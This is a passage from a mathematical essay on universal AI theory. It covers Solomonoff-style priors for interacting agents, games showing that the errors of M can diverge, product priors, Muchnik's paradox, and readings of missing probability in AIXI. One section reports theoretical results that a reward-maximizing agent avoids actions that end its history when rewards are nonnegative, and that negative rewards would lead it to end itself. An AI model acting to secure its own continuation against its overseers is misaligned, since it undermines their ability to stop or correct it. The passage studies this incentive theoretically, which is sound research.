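If Bob has a computable winning strategy, he can play it against an Alice who copies her weights from better and better approximations of M. His flow is then a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so M dominates it, which gives an upper bound on the errors of M. If Alice has a computable winning strategy, she can play it against a Bob who copies his flow from the approximations of M. Her weights are then lower semicomputable, so M dominates them too, and the errors of M must be large.

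The smallest interesting case has s = 1 and γ = 1. Alice first puts weight 1/4 on each of the strings 0 and 00. Bob now needs

(1/4)/B(0) + (1/4)/B(00) ≤ 1.

Since B(00) cannot exceed B(0), this requires B(0) to be at least 1/2. Alice still has weight 1/2 left, and her next move depends on what Bob did.

- If B(0) is more than 1/2, she puts the remaining weight on the string 1. Less than 1/2 of the flow can ever reach that string, so the ratio there is above 1.
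- If B(0) is exactly 1/2, then B(00) must also be 1/2. She puts the remaining weight on 01. Bob cannot take back the flow he sent to 00, so B(01) is at most 1/2. Even if he raises B(0) to 1, the ratios along the path through 0 and 01 add up to at least 1/4 + 1 = 5/4.

Alice wins either way, but only because Bob had to move before he knew where the second half of the weight would go. If he had known it would go on the string 1, he could have set B(0), B(00) and B(1) all to 1/2, which would have kept the sum at exactly 1 on both paths. If he had known it would go on 01, he could have put the whole unit on 0 and split it into 1/3 for 00 and 2/3 for 01, with the same result. In general, Bob can keep every sum at or below 1 if he sees all the weights in advance. The errors therefore diverge because algorithms can only approximate M from below.

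### How Alice forces larger sums

Andreev and Kumok turn this small advantage into an unlimited one. If Alice already has a strategy that forces the sum s, she can build one that forces s + ε. She puts weight ε on the string 0 and divides the rest into many equal portions. She then uses one portion at a time to play her old strategy, scaled down, on the extensions of a new string that begins with 0.

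If Bob sends too much flow to 0, little remains for the string 1, and Alice can play her earlier strategy there with all her unused portions. He therefore has to keep B(0) small at first, while she has many portions left. But when B(0) is small, the weight on 0 contributes ε/B(0), which is much more than ε. To avoid losing, Bob has to send some flow to each new string below 0. The amounts he needs add up to a whole unit by the time Alice's portions run out, so he loses.

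In Bauwens and Kuznetsov's version, ε is about 2^(−4s) and the number of portions is about 2^(5s). Each additional increase of 1 in the sum takes exponentially more rounds of this construction and exponentially longer strings, so the total error grows slowly with N.

### How Bob keeps the higher powers finite

For γ > 1, Bob's strategy is to send as little flow as possible. In a simplified version of the game, he only has to keep any path from containing C strings whose ratio w(x)/B(x) exceeds 1/C. Whenever C such strings appear on a path, he sends just enough extra flow along it to bring one of the ratios down to 1/C.

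One unit of flow is enough. Call the amount by which w(x) exceeds B(x)/C the excess at x. When Bob sends an additional flow δ, B rises by δ at all C strings, so the excess at each of them falls by δ/C and the total excess falls by at least δ. Only Alice's weights can increase the excess, and they add up to at most 1, so Bob never sends more than one unit in total.

In the full game, he uses the same rule for infinitely many thresholds at once. For each i, he allows fewer than i(i+1) · 2^i strings on a path to have ratios above 2^(−i). The strings with ratios between 2^(−i) and twice that value then contribute at most i(i+1) · 2^i · 2^(−γi) to the sum, up to a constant factor. For γ > 1 these bounds shrink exponentially and have a finite total, but for γ = 1 they are i(i+1) and their total is infinite.

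Bob's flow depends on the pattern, so M dominates it only with a factor of about 2^(−k). This factor enters the bound on each error directly, so the bound is exponential in k. In the proof for ξ, the same factor appears inside a logarithm and adds only k ln 2 to the total.

For classifiers, Bob can avoid most of this overhead by playing against all the classifiers of fewer than k bits at once. His flow then depends only on k, which takes about log k bits to describe. He divides the work into k groups. In the first group, he follows the majority prediction of the remaining classifiers at each new label. Any classifier in the minority moves on to the next group, so the number of classifiers at any point of the tree falls by at least half from one group to the next. This works because all classifiers predict at the same positions, which general patterns need not do. Bob can list the classifiers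 because they have a time limit.

### Convergence without dominance

In the simplest environment, which always returns the percept 0, there is an action sequence along which the errors e_n of M_norm tend to 0 but have an infinite sum. The joint probability that M_norm gives to the first t percepts is the product of the factors 1 − e_n over n ≤ t. This product is at most exp(−Σ_{n≤t} e_n), so it tends to 0 as t grows.

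A simple case shows how this can happen. If the nth prediction of the percept 0 were n/(n+1), the product of the first t predictions would be

1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · t/(t+1) = 1/(t+1).

After 999 cycles, the next prediction would be above 0.999, while the product would have fallen to 1/1000. The squared errors would add up to only about 0.64.

ξ gives the zeros at least a fixed positive probability under every action sequence, so even the normalized version of M_env does not dominate ξ. In a deterministic environment, the probability that the normalized version assigns to the correct next percept still converges to 1.

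The same argument shows that Wyeth and Hutter's theorem does not depend on the choice of M. Normalization can only increase the probability of a percept, so the unnormalized product also tends to 0. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove their result for every universal M, so no choice of M makes M_env dominate ξ, even if the unnormalized predictions converge for some choices.

The old problem of whether the sun will always rise illustrates the result. Let 0 stand for a sunrise. If an observer sees only zeros, the probability under M that the zeros will continue forever tends to 1. Suppose a box with no known connection to the sun also displays a bit each day. For some sequences of displayed bits, the observer becomes nearly certain each evening that the sun will rise the next morning. Yet the product of these predicted probabilities, from any day onwards, is 0. In this sense the observer expects the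 sun to fail to rise on some future day, but does not expect this on any particular day.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov themselves raise two objections to this reading. The product uses one particular sequence of displayed bits, which the observer does not know in advance. Also, an observer who knows which bits to predict can use a prior such as ξ, which gives no probabilities for the other bits. But such a prior does not help an observer who wants consistent probabilities for all the bits, for example because what counts as a catastrophe depends on what the box displays.

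### Whether an agent would ever take such actions

All the bad action sequences are incomputable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov add that the set of these sequences has probability 0 under any computable measure, so an agent with a computable policy, deterministic or random, almost surely avoids them.

This is weaker reassurance than it seems for the agents that theorists study with these priors, because a policy that maximizes expected reward under M is itself incomputable. The bad sequences are also not especially far from computable. In the game, Alice revises each part of her target path only finitely often, so an algorithm can keep revising its guess for each bit of a bad sequence until the guess is correct and no longer changes. For the related sum of m/M, Andreev and Kumok find a bad sequence whose ones mark the members of a set that an algorithm can list.

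Wyeth and Hutter instead reply that joint AIXI, the agent that maximizes reward under M_env, chooses its own actions and may never choose any of the bad sequences. An agent that pursues reward has no obvious reason to follow a sequence designed to make its predictions fail. The theorems so far describe how an adversary could make the predictor fail. Nobody has proved that joint AIXI avoids the bad sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

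ξ is also less safe than the comparison suggests, because it ignores only the probabilities of actions. Suppose that each percept contains an arbitrary observation and a reward that follows a simple rule. For an agent that always takes the same action, ξ is just another universal prior over sequences, and the rewards are selected bits. The total error of its normalized predictions of the rewards can then diverge, as it can for M. Hutter lists a version of this among the open problems about AIXI: how well does the agent cope with complex but irrelevant inputs?

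### Patterns that fix only probabilities

Many environments, such as the box with two buttons and a lamp, determine only the probability of each percept. No one yet knows whether M_norm learns such an environment under arbitrary actions. The proof for deterministic patterns relies on first mistakes, but when the lamp lights with probability 0.9, neither light nor darkness is a mistake. Lattimore and colleagues expected the problem to need a different approach, and Wyeth and Hutter think a positive answer is unlikely.

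Other predictors can learn random patterns of this kind. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, describes partial knowledge by a set of probability measures, such as all measures under which each even bit copies the bit before it. For any countable list of convex sets of this kind, Kosoy constructs a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability one, to every set on the list that contains the true measure. This holds even if an adversary chooses the rest of the process in response to the forecasts. The forecaster works like a betting market. Gamblers bet against any forecast that violates their set, and the market sets its prices so that the gamblers as a group make no profit. Each gambler can therefore win only a limited amount, whereas a gambler whose set contains the true measure would win without limit if the forecasts kept violating that set.

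*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves a similar result for a predictor much closer to M. The predictor is a universal prior over machines with a reflective oracle, and the same kind of machine can compute its conditional probabilities. The proof constructs a comparison world that uses the environment's probabilities for percepts and the predictor's probabilities for actions. This world belongs to the class, so the predictor dominates it. Both give each action the same probability, so the action probabilities cancel from their ratio, leaving a constant bound on the predictor's total disadvantage at the percepts, under any actions. For a deterministic environment, this makes even the plain sum of errors finite.

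The argument does not extend to M, because the comparison world would have to use M's conditional probabilities for the actions. These probabilities are not lower semicomputable in general, so M may not dominate that world.

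## Whether a universal prior splits into an agent part and an environment part

Any probability distribution P over histories is the product of a policy and an environment, because one can collect the conditional probabilities of the actions and those of the percepts separately:

P(a_1 e_1 … a_t e_t) = π(a||e) · ν(e||a),

where π(a||e) = P(a_1) · P(a_2|a_1 e_1) · … and ν(e||a) is the corresponding product for the percepts. *Directed Information* (2026) presents this identity as the causal counterpart of the ordinary chain rule.

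The same calculation splits M into M_env and a product of action probabilities. However, the universal mixtures for policies and environments contain only lower semicomputable functions, and the two parts of M might not both be lower semicomputable. If they were, M would equal, up to a constant factor, a universal prior for agents multiplied by a universal prior for environments, which a theorem of Bauwens rules out.

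### A prior that treats agent and environment as independent

Wyeth and Hutter define a mixture over all pairs of a lower semicomputable policy π and a lower semicomputable environment ν. (A policy here may also lose probability, so it is a chronological semimeasure with the roles of actions and percepts exchanged.) Each pair has the weight 2^(−K(π)) · 2^(−K(ν)), which makes agent and environment independent. Because every weight is a product, the whole sum is a product too:

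ξ_dual(a_1 e_1 … a_t e_t) = ζ(a||e) · ξ(e||a),

where ζ is the mixture of all the policies with weights 2^(−K(π)), and ξ is the chronological mixture.

In the earlier example of the box with two buttons, a left press could be evidence for one explanation of the lamp because each explanation had its own probabilities for the presses. A product prior instead pairs every policy with every explanation and weights them independently, so a press is evidence only about the agent and changes only the weights of the policies. The predictions of percepts are then exactly those of ξ.

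Wyeth and Hutter attribute the independence assumption to Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023) defined in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. AIXI plans by searching through its possible future actions, whereas Self-AIXI predicts its future actions from its past ones. It has a mixture of policies, which it reweights after each action, and a separate mixture of environments, which it reweights after each percept. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that its later actions will follow the policy mixture. Catt and colleagues do not specify which policies and environments the mixtures contain, so ξ_dual is the prior for one particular choice.

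M dominates ξ_dual, the product of ζ and ξ, because ξ_dual is one of the semimeasures in the mixture M. It is lower semicomputable because ζ and ξ are, and multiplying their approximations from below gives an approximation of the product from below. It is a semimeasure over histories because the total over all continuations of a history cannot exceed the value of the history itself. ζ ensures this when the next symbol is an action, and ξ ensures it when the next symbol is a percept.

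### A game that Bauwens's factors lose

For the converse question, let actions and percepts be single bits, so that the odd-numbered bits of a history are actions and the even-numbered bits are percepts. Bauwens calls a chronological semimeasure for the percepts an even semimeasure and one for the actions an odd semimeasure. The theorem concerns any lower semicomputable odd semimeasure Q_odd and even semimeasure Q_ev. For each such pair there are a lower semicomputable semimeasure P over whole histories and a sequence ω such that, for every n,

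P(ω_1…ω_2n) ≥ (4/3)^n · Q_odd(ω_1…ω_2n) · Q_ev(ω_1…ω_2n).

The number 4/3 comes from a game with one action and one percept. Alice assigns weights totaling at most 3/4 to the four histories 00, 01, 10 and 11. Bob chooses probabilities for the two actions and, after each action, for the two percepts. Both players may raise their numbers but not lower them. Bob wins if, for every history, the product of his probabilities for the action and the percept ends up above Alice's weight.

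Alice starts by putting 1/4 on the history 00. Bob's product there has to exceed 1/4, so at least one of its two factors has to exceed 1/2. Alice waits until this happens and then makes her last move.

- If Bob has given action 0 a probability above 1/2, she puts 1/2 on the history 11. Action 1 can now never reach probability 1/2, so Bob's product on 11 stays below 1/2.
- If he has instead given percept 0 a probability above 1/2 after action 0, she puts 1/2 on the history 01. Percept 1 can then never reach probability 1/2 after action 0, so his product on 01 stays below 1/2.

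Bob would have won if he had known Alice's last move in advance. If she put weight 1/4 on 00 and 1/2 on 11, he could have given the actions probabilities near 1/3 and 2/3 and made the percept almost certain after each action. If she put weight 1/4 on 00 and 1/2 on 01, he could have made action 0 almost certain and given the percepts probabilities near 1/3 and 2/3. Alice wins because Bob has to commit to one of these splits before he sees her last move.

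She needs a total weight of only 3/4. Multiplying all her weights by 4/3 brings the total to 1 and puts her ahead of Bob's product by a factor of 4/3 on the history where she wins.

Bauwens repeats the game in every cycle, with one ceiling on the value of Q_odd on the history so far and another on the value of Q_ev. Both ceilings start at 1. If neither function ever passes half its ceiling on the continuation 00, the sequence continues with 00 and both ceilings fall by half. If Q_odd passes half its ceiling first, the sequence continues with 11 and the ceiling for Q_odd falls by half. If Q_ev does so first, the sequence continues with 01 and the ceiling for Q_ev falls by half.

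P gives each history constructed in this way (4/3)^n times the product of its ceilings. The continuation 00 multiplies that product by 1/4, and the only other possible continuation multiplies it by 1/2. The two resulting products add up to 3/4 of the previous one. With the additional factor of 4/3, the values P gives the continuations add up to exactly the value it gives the history, so P is a semimeasure. P is also lower semicomputable, because an algorithm can start with 00 and add weight to another continuation when it finds that a function has passed half its ceiling.

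The theorem applies to the two factors of the product prior, ζ and ξ. Since M dominates P, the ratio of M to ξ_dual along some sequence is at least a constant times (4/3)^n. The value of (4/3)^n is about 18 after ten cycles and about three trillion after a hundred. The product prior therefore does not dominate M, and no other product of lower semicomputable factors does either, because the theorem covers every pair.

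### The two halves of a joint prior

The theorem also implies that the two halves of a lower semicomputable joint semimeasure need not both be lower semicomputable. If both halves of P were lower semicomputable, ζ would dominate the half for actions and ξ the half for percepts, so their product would dominate P, contradicting the theorem. By the same argument, at least one of M_env and the product of M's action probabilities is not lower semicomputable, although Bauwens's theorem does not determine which.

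Alice's moves show how this happens. After her first move, all the weight is on 00, so percept 0 has conditional probability 1 after action 0. If she then puts 1/2 on 01, that probability drops to 1/3. If she instead puts 1/2 on 11, the probability of action 0 drops from 1 to 1/3. Her weights never decrease, but the ratios between them can, and an approximation from below cannot be lowered when a ratio falls.

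Both parts are lower semicomputable if every one-step probability is, as in Ortega's class of worlds. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) characterizes such semimeasures as those that a probabilistic machine can sample one symbol at a time. For each symbol, the machine receives the visible history and tosses new coins. A program in the definition of M may instead keep the results of earlier coin tosses hidden and use them later for both actions and percepts.

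### Two actors learning a dialogue

Bauwens explains the result in terms of program lengths by comparing it to two actors learning a play. If the play consists of two separate monologues, learning them should take the actors as much effort in total as it would take one person to learn the whole script. In a dialogue, each actor has to say only their own lines and hears the other's as cues. Actors often find that once they have learned their own lines, they can recite the whole play, which suggests that their combined effort can be greater than one person's, though one might expect it to be the same.

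Let C(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints the string x and halts. Let C_odd(x) be the length of the shortest interactive program that produces each odd-numbered bit of x from the bits before it, and define C_even(x) in the same way for the even-numbered bits. By the on-line coding theorem, these two lengths are close to the negative logarithms of ζ and ξ. The factor of (4/3)^n therefore becomes a difference in length. For some sequence, the first n bits satisfy

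C_odd + C_even ≥ C + 0.207 · n − O(log n),

where 0.207 is half the binary logarithm of 4/3, rounded down. For a dialogue of 10,000 bits, the two actors together have to learn about 2,000 bits more than the script contains, apart from the logarithmic term.

The sum C_odd + C_even can exceed 2C by at most a constant, because a program that produces the whole sequence can also produce either part. Bauwens shows that the factor of 2 cannot be improved. For every ε > 0, there is a sequence for which C_odd and C_even are both at least (1 − ε) · C on all sufficiently long prefixes. Similar sequences exist for any number of parties taking turns, so if ten parties take turns, each one's part can be almost as complex as the whole sequence.

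This is a failure of the chain rule, by which C(x,y) equals C(x) + C(y|x) up to a logarithmic term for two separate strings. For Shannon entropy, which measures information by probabilities, the rule is exact and also holds for dialogues. For interactive programs, the rule fails only when one divides the dialogue between the speakers, so it still holds over time. For example, an actor's part in a two-act play contains as much information as the part in the first act plus the part in the second act given the first, up to a logarithmic term.

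### How large the excess can be

The excess C_odd + C_even − C is at most n/2 plus a constant, because C_odd is at most about C and C_even is at most about n/2. The bound on C_even holds because a program can contain all the even-numbered bits.

Bauwens raises the lower bound from 0.207 to 0.292 per bit with a better strategy for Alice. She begins with 1/9 on each of the histories 00 and 10. Once Bob's products exceed both weights, she puts 4/9 on the history where percept 1 follows the action he currently considers less likely. Her weights total 2/3, so she gains a factor of 3/2 in each cycle. Each cycle has two bits, so the gain per bit is half the binary logarithm of 3/2, or about 0.292.

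Alice can't do better in a single cycle, because Bob wins if her total has to stay below 2/3. If Bob could combine his winning strategies for single cycles into one for long histories, 0.292 would be the exact answer. Bauwens doesn't know how to combine them, so he gives Bob a weaker strategy that does extend to long histories. With it, he proves that the largest possible excess per bit is strictly below 1/2, and a numerical search for the best parameters gives an upper bound of 0.491. The exact value is unknown.

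### Exchanging the order of the bits

Swapping the two bits in each pair, so that every percept comes before its action, can remove the excess. In the sequence built with the factor 4/3, each pair is 00, 11 or 01. If the second bit is 0, the first is also 0. If the second bit is 1, then Q_odd or Q_ev must have passed half its ceiling. An algorithm can run the approximations until one of the functions passes, and which one passes first determines the first bit.

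An actor that receives the second bit of each pair before it outputs the first therefore needs only a short, fixed program. The other actor still needs about C bits, so the total is C plus a logarithmic term. Whether the agent and environment both have to store the same information can therefore depend on which of them moves first in each cycle.

Bauwens relates this to a problem in the study of causes. Suppose a researcher measures two parts of a brain at regular intervals, too coarsely to see which part responds to the other. The researcher could add the lengths of the two interactive programs for each order and choose the order with the smaller total. Without a time delay, Shannon information cannot distinguish the two directions. But Bauwens warns that the example depends heavily on shortest descriptions being uncomputable, whereas practical decompression programs always halt.

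### Why computable priors do split

Bauwens proves that every computable semimeasure is the product of a computable odd semimeasure and a computable even one. When the probabilities are positive, one can compute the conditional probability of each symbol to any desired accuracy, then multiply the probabilities of the actions together and those of the percepts together. In the game, Bob could then wait for Alice's final weights before choosing his split.

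The product prior therefore dominates every computable joint distribution, though with a smaller constant than M. Suppose a 100-bit program describes a world together with the agent in it. M gives this world a weight of about 2^(−100). The product prior uses separate programs for the agent and the environment, so any code they have in common is counted twice. If both programs must contain all 100 bits, the pair has a weight of about 2^(−200).

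When the policy and environment are both computable, replacing M with the product prior ξ_dual loses only a constant factor. Let μ be the distribution over histories that they produce together. The ratio M/μ behaves like the capital of a gambler betting at fair odds, so it stays bounded with probability one. Since ξ_dual is at least a fixed fraction of μ, M/ξ_dual stays bounded too. Histories along which M/ξ_dual is unbounded therefore have probability zero under every computable distribution. This argument does not cover agents such as AIXI, whose policies are not computable.

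Bauwens and Marchenko (2025), in *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive*, restore the chain rule for dialogues by limiting memory. Let C^s(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x using at most s bits of memory, and define the odd and even versions similarly. For a string of n bits, they prove that

C_odd^s′(x) + C_even^s′(x) ≤ C^s(x) + O(log s + log n), where s′ = s + 6n + O(1).

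For a dialogue of 10,000 bits and a memory of a million bits, each of the two actors needs about 60,000 more bits of memory, and the extra program length is only logarithmic.

The proof replaces M with a semimeasure that a machine can compute exactly. Let k be C^s(x) + 1. For any string y, let Q(y) be the number of n-bit strings that begin with y and have space-bounded complexity below k, divided by 2^k. Fewer than 2^k programs are shorter than k bits, so Q of the empty string is below 1. A machine with slightly more than s bits of memory can decide whether a string is counted, so it can compute Q and its conditional probabilities. Q splits into an odd and an even part, and a space-bounded coding theorem turns each part into an interactive program. Since Q(x) is at least 2^(−k), the two programs have total length about k.

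The theorem is consistent with the failure for unlimited memory because its log s term grows without bound with s. Bauwens and Marchenko see no hope of a similar theorem for limited time, because it would contradict the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Bauwens's example is a dialogue about two large primes and their product. An actor who hears the primes first can quickly multiply them, but one who hears the product first has to factor it.

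### Muchnik's paradox

Suppose two referees toss a coin on alternate days. Muchnik (2008), in *Algorithmic randomness and splitting of supermartingales*, proved that the combined sequence can be non-random even if someone who knows all the earlier tosses of both referees can find no flaw in either one's tosses.

A sequence is Martin-Löf random if no gambler whose capital an algorithm can approximate from below wins an unlimited amount by betting on it at fair odds. Muchnik constructs a sequence on which one such gambler wins without limit, but every such gambler who bets only on odd days or only on even days fails to. The sequence is therefore not random, but one cannot attribute the flaw to either the odd-day referee or the even-day referee.

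The paradox does not arise for gamblers with computable strategies. One assistant can copy such a gambler's bets, as proportions of capital, on odd days, and another can copy them on even days. If all three start with capital 1, the gambler's capital is always the product of the assistants' capitals, so when the gambler reaches a million, at least one assistant has a thousand or more. This is the same split as for a computable semimeasure. It fails for Muchnik's gamblers because an algorithm that approximates their capital from below does not necessarily let us compute the proportions they bet.

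The paradox gives another proof that the product prior does not dominate M. Along Muchnik's sequence, the ratio of M to the fair-coin distribution is unbounded, but the corresponding ratios for ζ and ξ are both bounded, so the ratio for their product is too. Bauwens's theorem also gives a rate of growth.

Van Lambalgen's theorem implies that if each referee's tosses are random even to someone who knows all the other referee's tosses, including future ones, then the combined sequence is random. Muchnik's combined sequence is not random, so someone who could see one referee's future tosses, which the restricted gamblers cannot, could win by betting on the other's.

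In *Aspects of Muchnik's paradox in restricted betting*, Barmpalias and Liu (2022) construct a sequence with a much more obvious flaw. For each pair of tosses, an algorithm lists at most three of the four possible outcomes, and the actual outcome is always on the list. A gambler who bets on pairs can multiply their capital by 4/3 each time, while gamblers restricted to odd or even tosses still fail. The algorithm first lists 00 and 10. If the restricted gamblers' combined capital grows too large on both, it adds either 01 or 11, whichever starts with the toss that leaves the odd-toss gambler with less money. After that first toss, the even-toss gambler has already committed so much to 0 that a 1 brings the combined capital back below the limit.

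The shortest descriptions of such a sequence's beginnings have at most about 0.79 bits per toss in the long run, but the sequence cannot be too predictable. Barmpalias and Liu prove that if the description length repeatedly falls below some fixed rate under 0.5 bits per toss, both kinds of restricted gambler can win on the sequence. For each string of length n with such a short description, the gambler sets aside 2^(−n/2) and stakes all of it on every second toss. If the string occurs, about n/2 successive doublings bring this sum to about 1, and infinitely many such strings make the total unbounded. No one knows how far below 0.79 the rate can go.

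The paradox also arises when the two referees split the tosses unequally. In *Irreducibility of enumerable betting strategies* (2021), Barmpalias and Liu construct a nonrandom sequence on which every gambler who must sit out one round in each block of a fixed length fails, however long the blocks are. If every thousandth bit of this sequence is an action and the rest are percepts, the ratio of M to the fair-coin distribution is still unbounded, but the corresponding ratios for the universal mixture of policies and the universal mixture of environments stay bounded.

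## What the missing probability means

In sequence prediction, missing probability only makes the predictions less accurate. In the interactive case, its amount depends on the action. After a history h and an action a, an environment ν leaves

L_ν(ha) = 1 − Σ ν(e|ha)

of the probability without a percept, where the sum runs over all percepts e. For the earlier environment that hangs only after action 1, L_ν is 0 after action 0 and 1 after action 1. An agent can therefore steer towards missing probability or away from it. Which it does depends on the value that its decision rule gives to the missing part.

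A small environment from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* shows how much can depend on this. Action 1 always pays a reward of 1. Action 2 pays 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise no percept arrives and the history ends. Later rewards count for less: the reward in cycle t has the weight 2^(−t), which keeps the infinite sum finite. Always taking action 1 is then worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives its tth reward only if the environment responds t times in a row, which has probability 2^(−t), so this policy is worth

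Σ 2^(−t) · 2^(−t) · 2 = 2/3.

Both actions have an expected reward of 1 within a single cycle. Action 2 is worse only because it may end the history, after which the calculation counts all later rewards as 0. Other ways of treating the missing half of the probability give always taking action 2 a value anywhere from 0 to 2, and some of them make it the better choice.

### The history may end

The missing probability may be the chance that the interaction stops. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) calls this the agent's death. A policy chooses an action only after a complete cycle, so if a percept never arrives, the agent never acts again.

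The same situation can be described without missing probability by adding a new percept d with reward 0. After the history h and the action a, d has probability L_ν(ha), and the other percepts keep their probabilities. Once d has appeared, it repeats forever, whatever the agent does. The probabilities now add up to 1, so the new environment is a measure. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value in both environments, because histories without d contribute the same rewards with the same probabilities, and every cycle with d contributes 0. An agent that maximizes expected reward therefore treats missing probability as a permanent state of zero reward, although nobody has specified a reward for ending.

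This zero stays fixed when the other rewards change. Under a proper measure, subtracting a constant c from every reward doesn't change the agent's choices, because every policy loses c in every cycle. If the history can end, a policy loses c only in the cycles it reaches. In the example, always taking action 1 is then worth 1 − c and always taking action 2 is worth (2 − c)/3, which are equal at c = 1/2. At c = 0.8, both rewards are still positive, but the values are 0.2 and 0.4, so the agent prefers action 2, which may end the history.

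Martin and colleagues prove the extreme cases for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some action has positive value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to end the history. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. Ending is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

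"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" tentatively suggests negative rewards as a safeguard, because an agent given them would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further. The paper acknowledges that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. The proposal also assumes that the agent's model loses probability where the real machine would stop working.

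### Rewards earned before the end

Even if the history may end, one still has to decide whether rewards received before the end count. The recursive value function, used so far, counts them. For a policy that produces the actions a_1, a_2 and so on, the value is

Σ_t Σ γ_t · r_t · ν(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t),

where γ_t is the weight of the reward r_t and the inner sum runs over all percept sequences of length t. Each reward has the probability of the history up to that reward. The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the value of a history is the expected next reward plus the expected value of the longer history.

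Hutter's 2005 book instead uses the iterative value function for agents with an infinite future:

lim_{m→∞} Σ (γ_1 r_1 + … + γ_m r_m) · ν(e_1…e_m || a_1…a_m).

The iterative value weights the whole sum of rewards up to cycle m by the probability that the history reaches cycle m. As m grows, only histories that never end contribute. The two value functions agree for a measure, but not when probability is missing. In the example, an agent that always takes action 2 reaches cycle m with probability 2^(−m), and its rewards up to then add up to less than 2. Their product goes to 0 as m grows, so the iterative value of this policy is 0.

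Leike and Hutter give an example in which this leads an agent to choose the smaller reward. One action gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward ε, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent with the iterative value function takes ε, because that function does not count rewards in histories that end. Leike and Hutter explain this older definition as a natural adaptation of minimax search, the standard method for games such as chess, where the two definitions do not differ. They prefer the recursive function, which correctly maximizes expected reward and is easier to approximate.

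### What an agent learns by surviving

AIXI has no access to the true risk that the history ends, so it relies on ξ's estimate. Suppose a mixture gives weight 0.9 to the environment above and 0.1 to a safe version in which action 2 always gives a reward of 2. If the agent takes action 2 ten times and the history continues each time, each response halves the odds of the risky version, which fall from 9 : 1 to 9 : 1024. The estimated risk of the next use falls from 0.45 to about 0.004, although the true risk may still be 1/2.

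Martin and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Whenever a history continues despite a risk of ending, the true environment loses weight relative to its normalized version, which has no missing probability. Only the end of the history could be evidence for the true environment over the normalized one, and the agent cannot learn from that. If the true environment is computable and the history continues forever, ξ's missing probability tends to 0 with probability one, even if the true risk does not.

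The estimated risk need not fall for actions that the agent avoids. In the two-version mixture, an agent that maximizes the recursive value always takes action 1, for a value of 1. The best plan that starts with action 2 is to take it once and then switch to action 1, but this plan is worth only 0.825. Both versions predict the same percepts after action 1, so the estimated risk of action 2 stays at 0.45 forever, even if action 2 is safe. The interpretation therefore still matters after a long interaction, because the missing probability may have almost vanished for the actions taken but not for the alternatives.

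On the termination reading, the probability that M loses at an action is the chance that the agent stops before it acts again. M_env keeps only the percept predictions, so this chance never directly lowers a plan's value. Suppose a robot's processor may burn out after a certain percept. A plan that leads to that percept loses value if the modeled history ends after the robot's next action, but not if it ends before that action. In the second case, the next action only counts as evidence against the worlds in which the robot would have stopped.

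### The hypotheses may have stopped predicting

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* interprets the missing probability as a chance of death, as do Wyeth and Hutter in their work on joint AIXI. But in *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth doubts that anyone has sufficiently justified this interpretation.

The missing probability can also be interpreted as a program in the mixture ceasing to produce predictions while the world goes on. Wyeth defends this view in the post *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. AIXI uses programs to predict its percepts, and one can use a program this way without believing that the world ends when the program's output does. Most theorems about AIXI assume that the true environment is a measure, so that only the agent's prior has missing probability.

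Wyeth also argues that missing probability is a poor indicator of the agent's destruction. Under the prior, a history is most likely to end after a stretch that a short program can describe. Some of these endpoints may coincide with a destructive event, but many have nothing to do with one. For instance, a program might print a million identical percepts and halt. Conversely, AIXI could foresee that its hardware will be destroyed without expecting the percepts to stop. It might predict blank percepts, or a world that its actions no longer affect.

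Approximations of the prior provide another argument against the termination reading. When a computer runs the programs for a limited time, some have not yet printed their next percept, so their weight is missing too. The termination reading would count weight that is missing only because a calculation is slow as a risk of death. Wyeth suggests also treating these programs as making no prediction.

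### The worst compatible measure

If the missing probability represents ignorance, a semimeasure describes a set of probability measures. Let ν now stand for the semimeasure over whole histories that an environment and a policy produce together, and assume that the empty history has probability 1. A measure p over infinite histories is compatible with ν if p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. Here ν(A) includes the probability missing at a finite history only if all of that history's infinite continuations belong to A. Wyeth and Hutter call the set of compatible measures the core of ν. Its members are the measures obtained by distributing the probability missing at each history among that history's continuations in any way.

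For a nonnegative utility function u on infinite histories, the Choquet integral is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where b runs from 0 to infinity. For an ordinary measure, this is the expected utility. Suppose that a single percept pays 2 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.5, that 0.2 is missing, and that no other rewards are possible. The utility is certain to be at least 1, since every way of filling the gap gives at least that much. It is at least 2 only with probability 0.3. The integral is therefore 1 + 0.3 = 1.3.

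The worst compatible measure gives the same number. It assigns the missing 0.2 to the reward 1, so the expectation is 0.3 · 2 + 0.7 · 1 = 1.3. For bounded utilities and the semimeasures considered here, the Choquet integral is always the lowest expected utility that any compatible measure gives. An agent that maximizes it therefore chooses the policy with the best worst case. Wyeth imagines an adversary called Murphy, who can distribute the missing probability however he likes among the continuations of the history where it went missing, but cannot change any other probabilities.

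*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals the recursive value if the possible rewards form a finite set of nonnegative numbers that includes 0. The worst continuation then gives reward 0 forever, which has the same value as the interaction ending.

In the environment with two actions, the rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 forever. If the agent always takes action 2, a percept first fails to arrive in cycle t with probability 2^(−t). Rewards of 1 from that cycle onwards are worth 2^(−(t−1)). The worst case therefore adds

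Σ 2^(−t) · 2^(−(t−1)) = 2/3

to the recursive value, for a total of 4/3. This is more than the value 1 of always taking action 1, so the pessimistic agent chooses action 2. If 0 were also a possible reward, the value would fall back to 2/3 and the agent would choose action 1.

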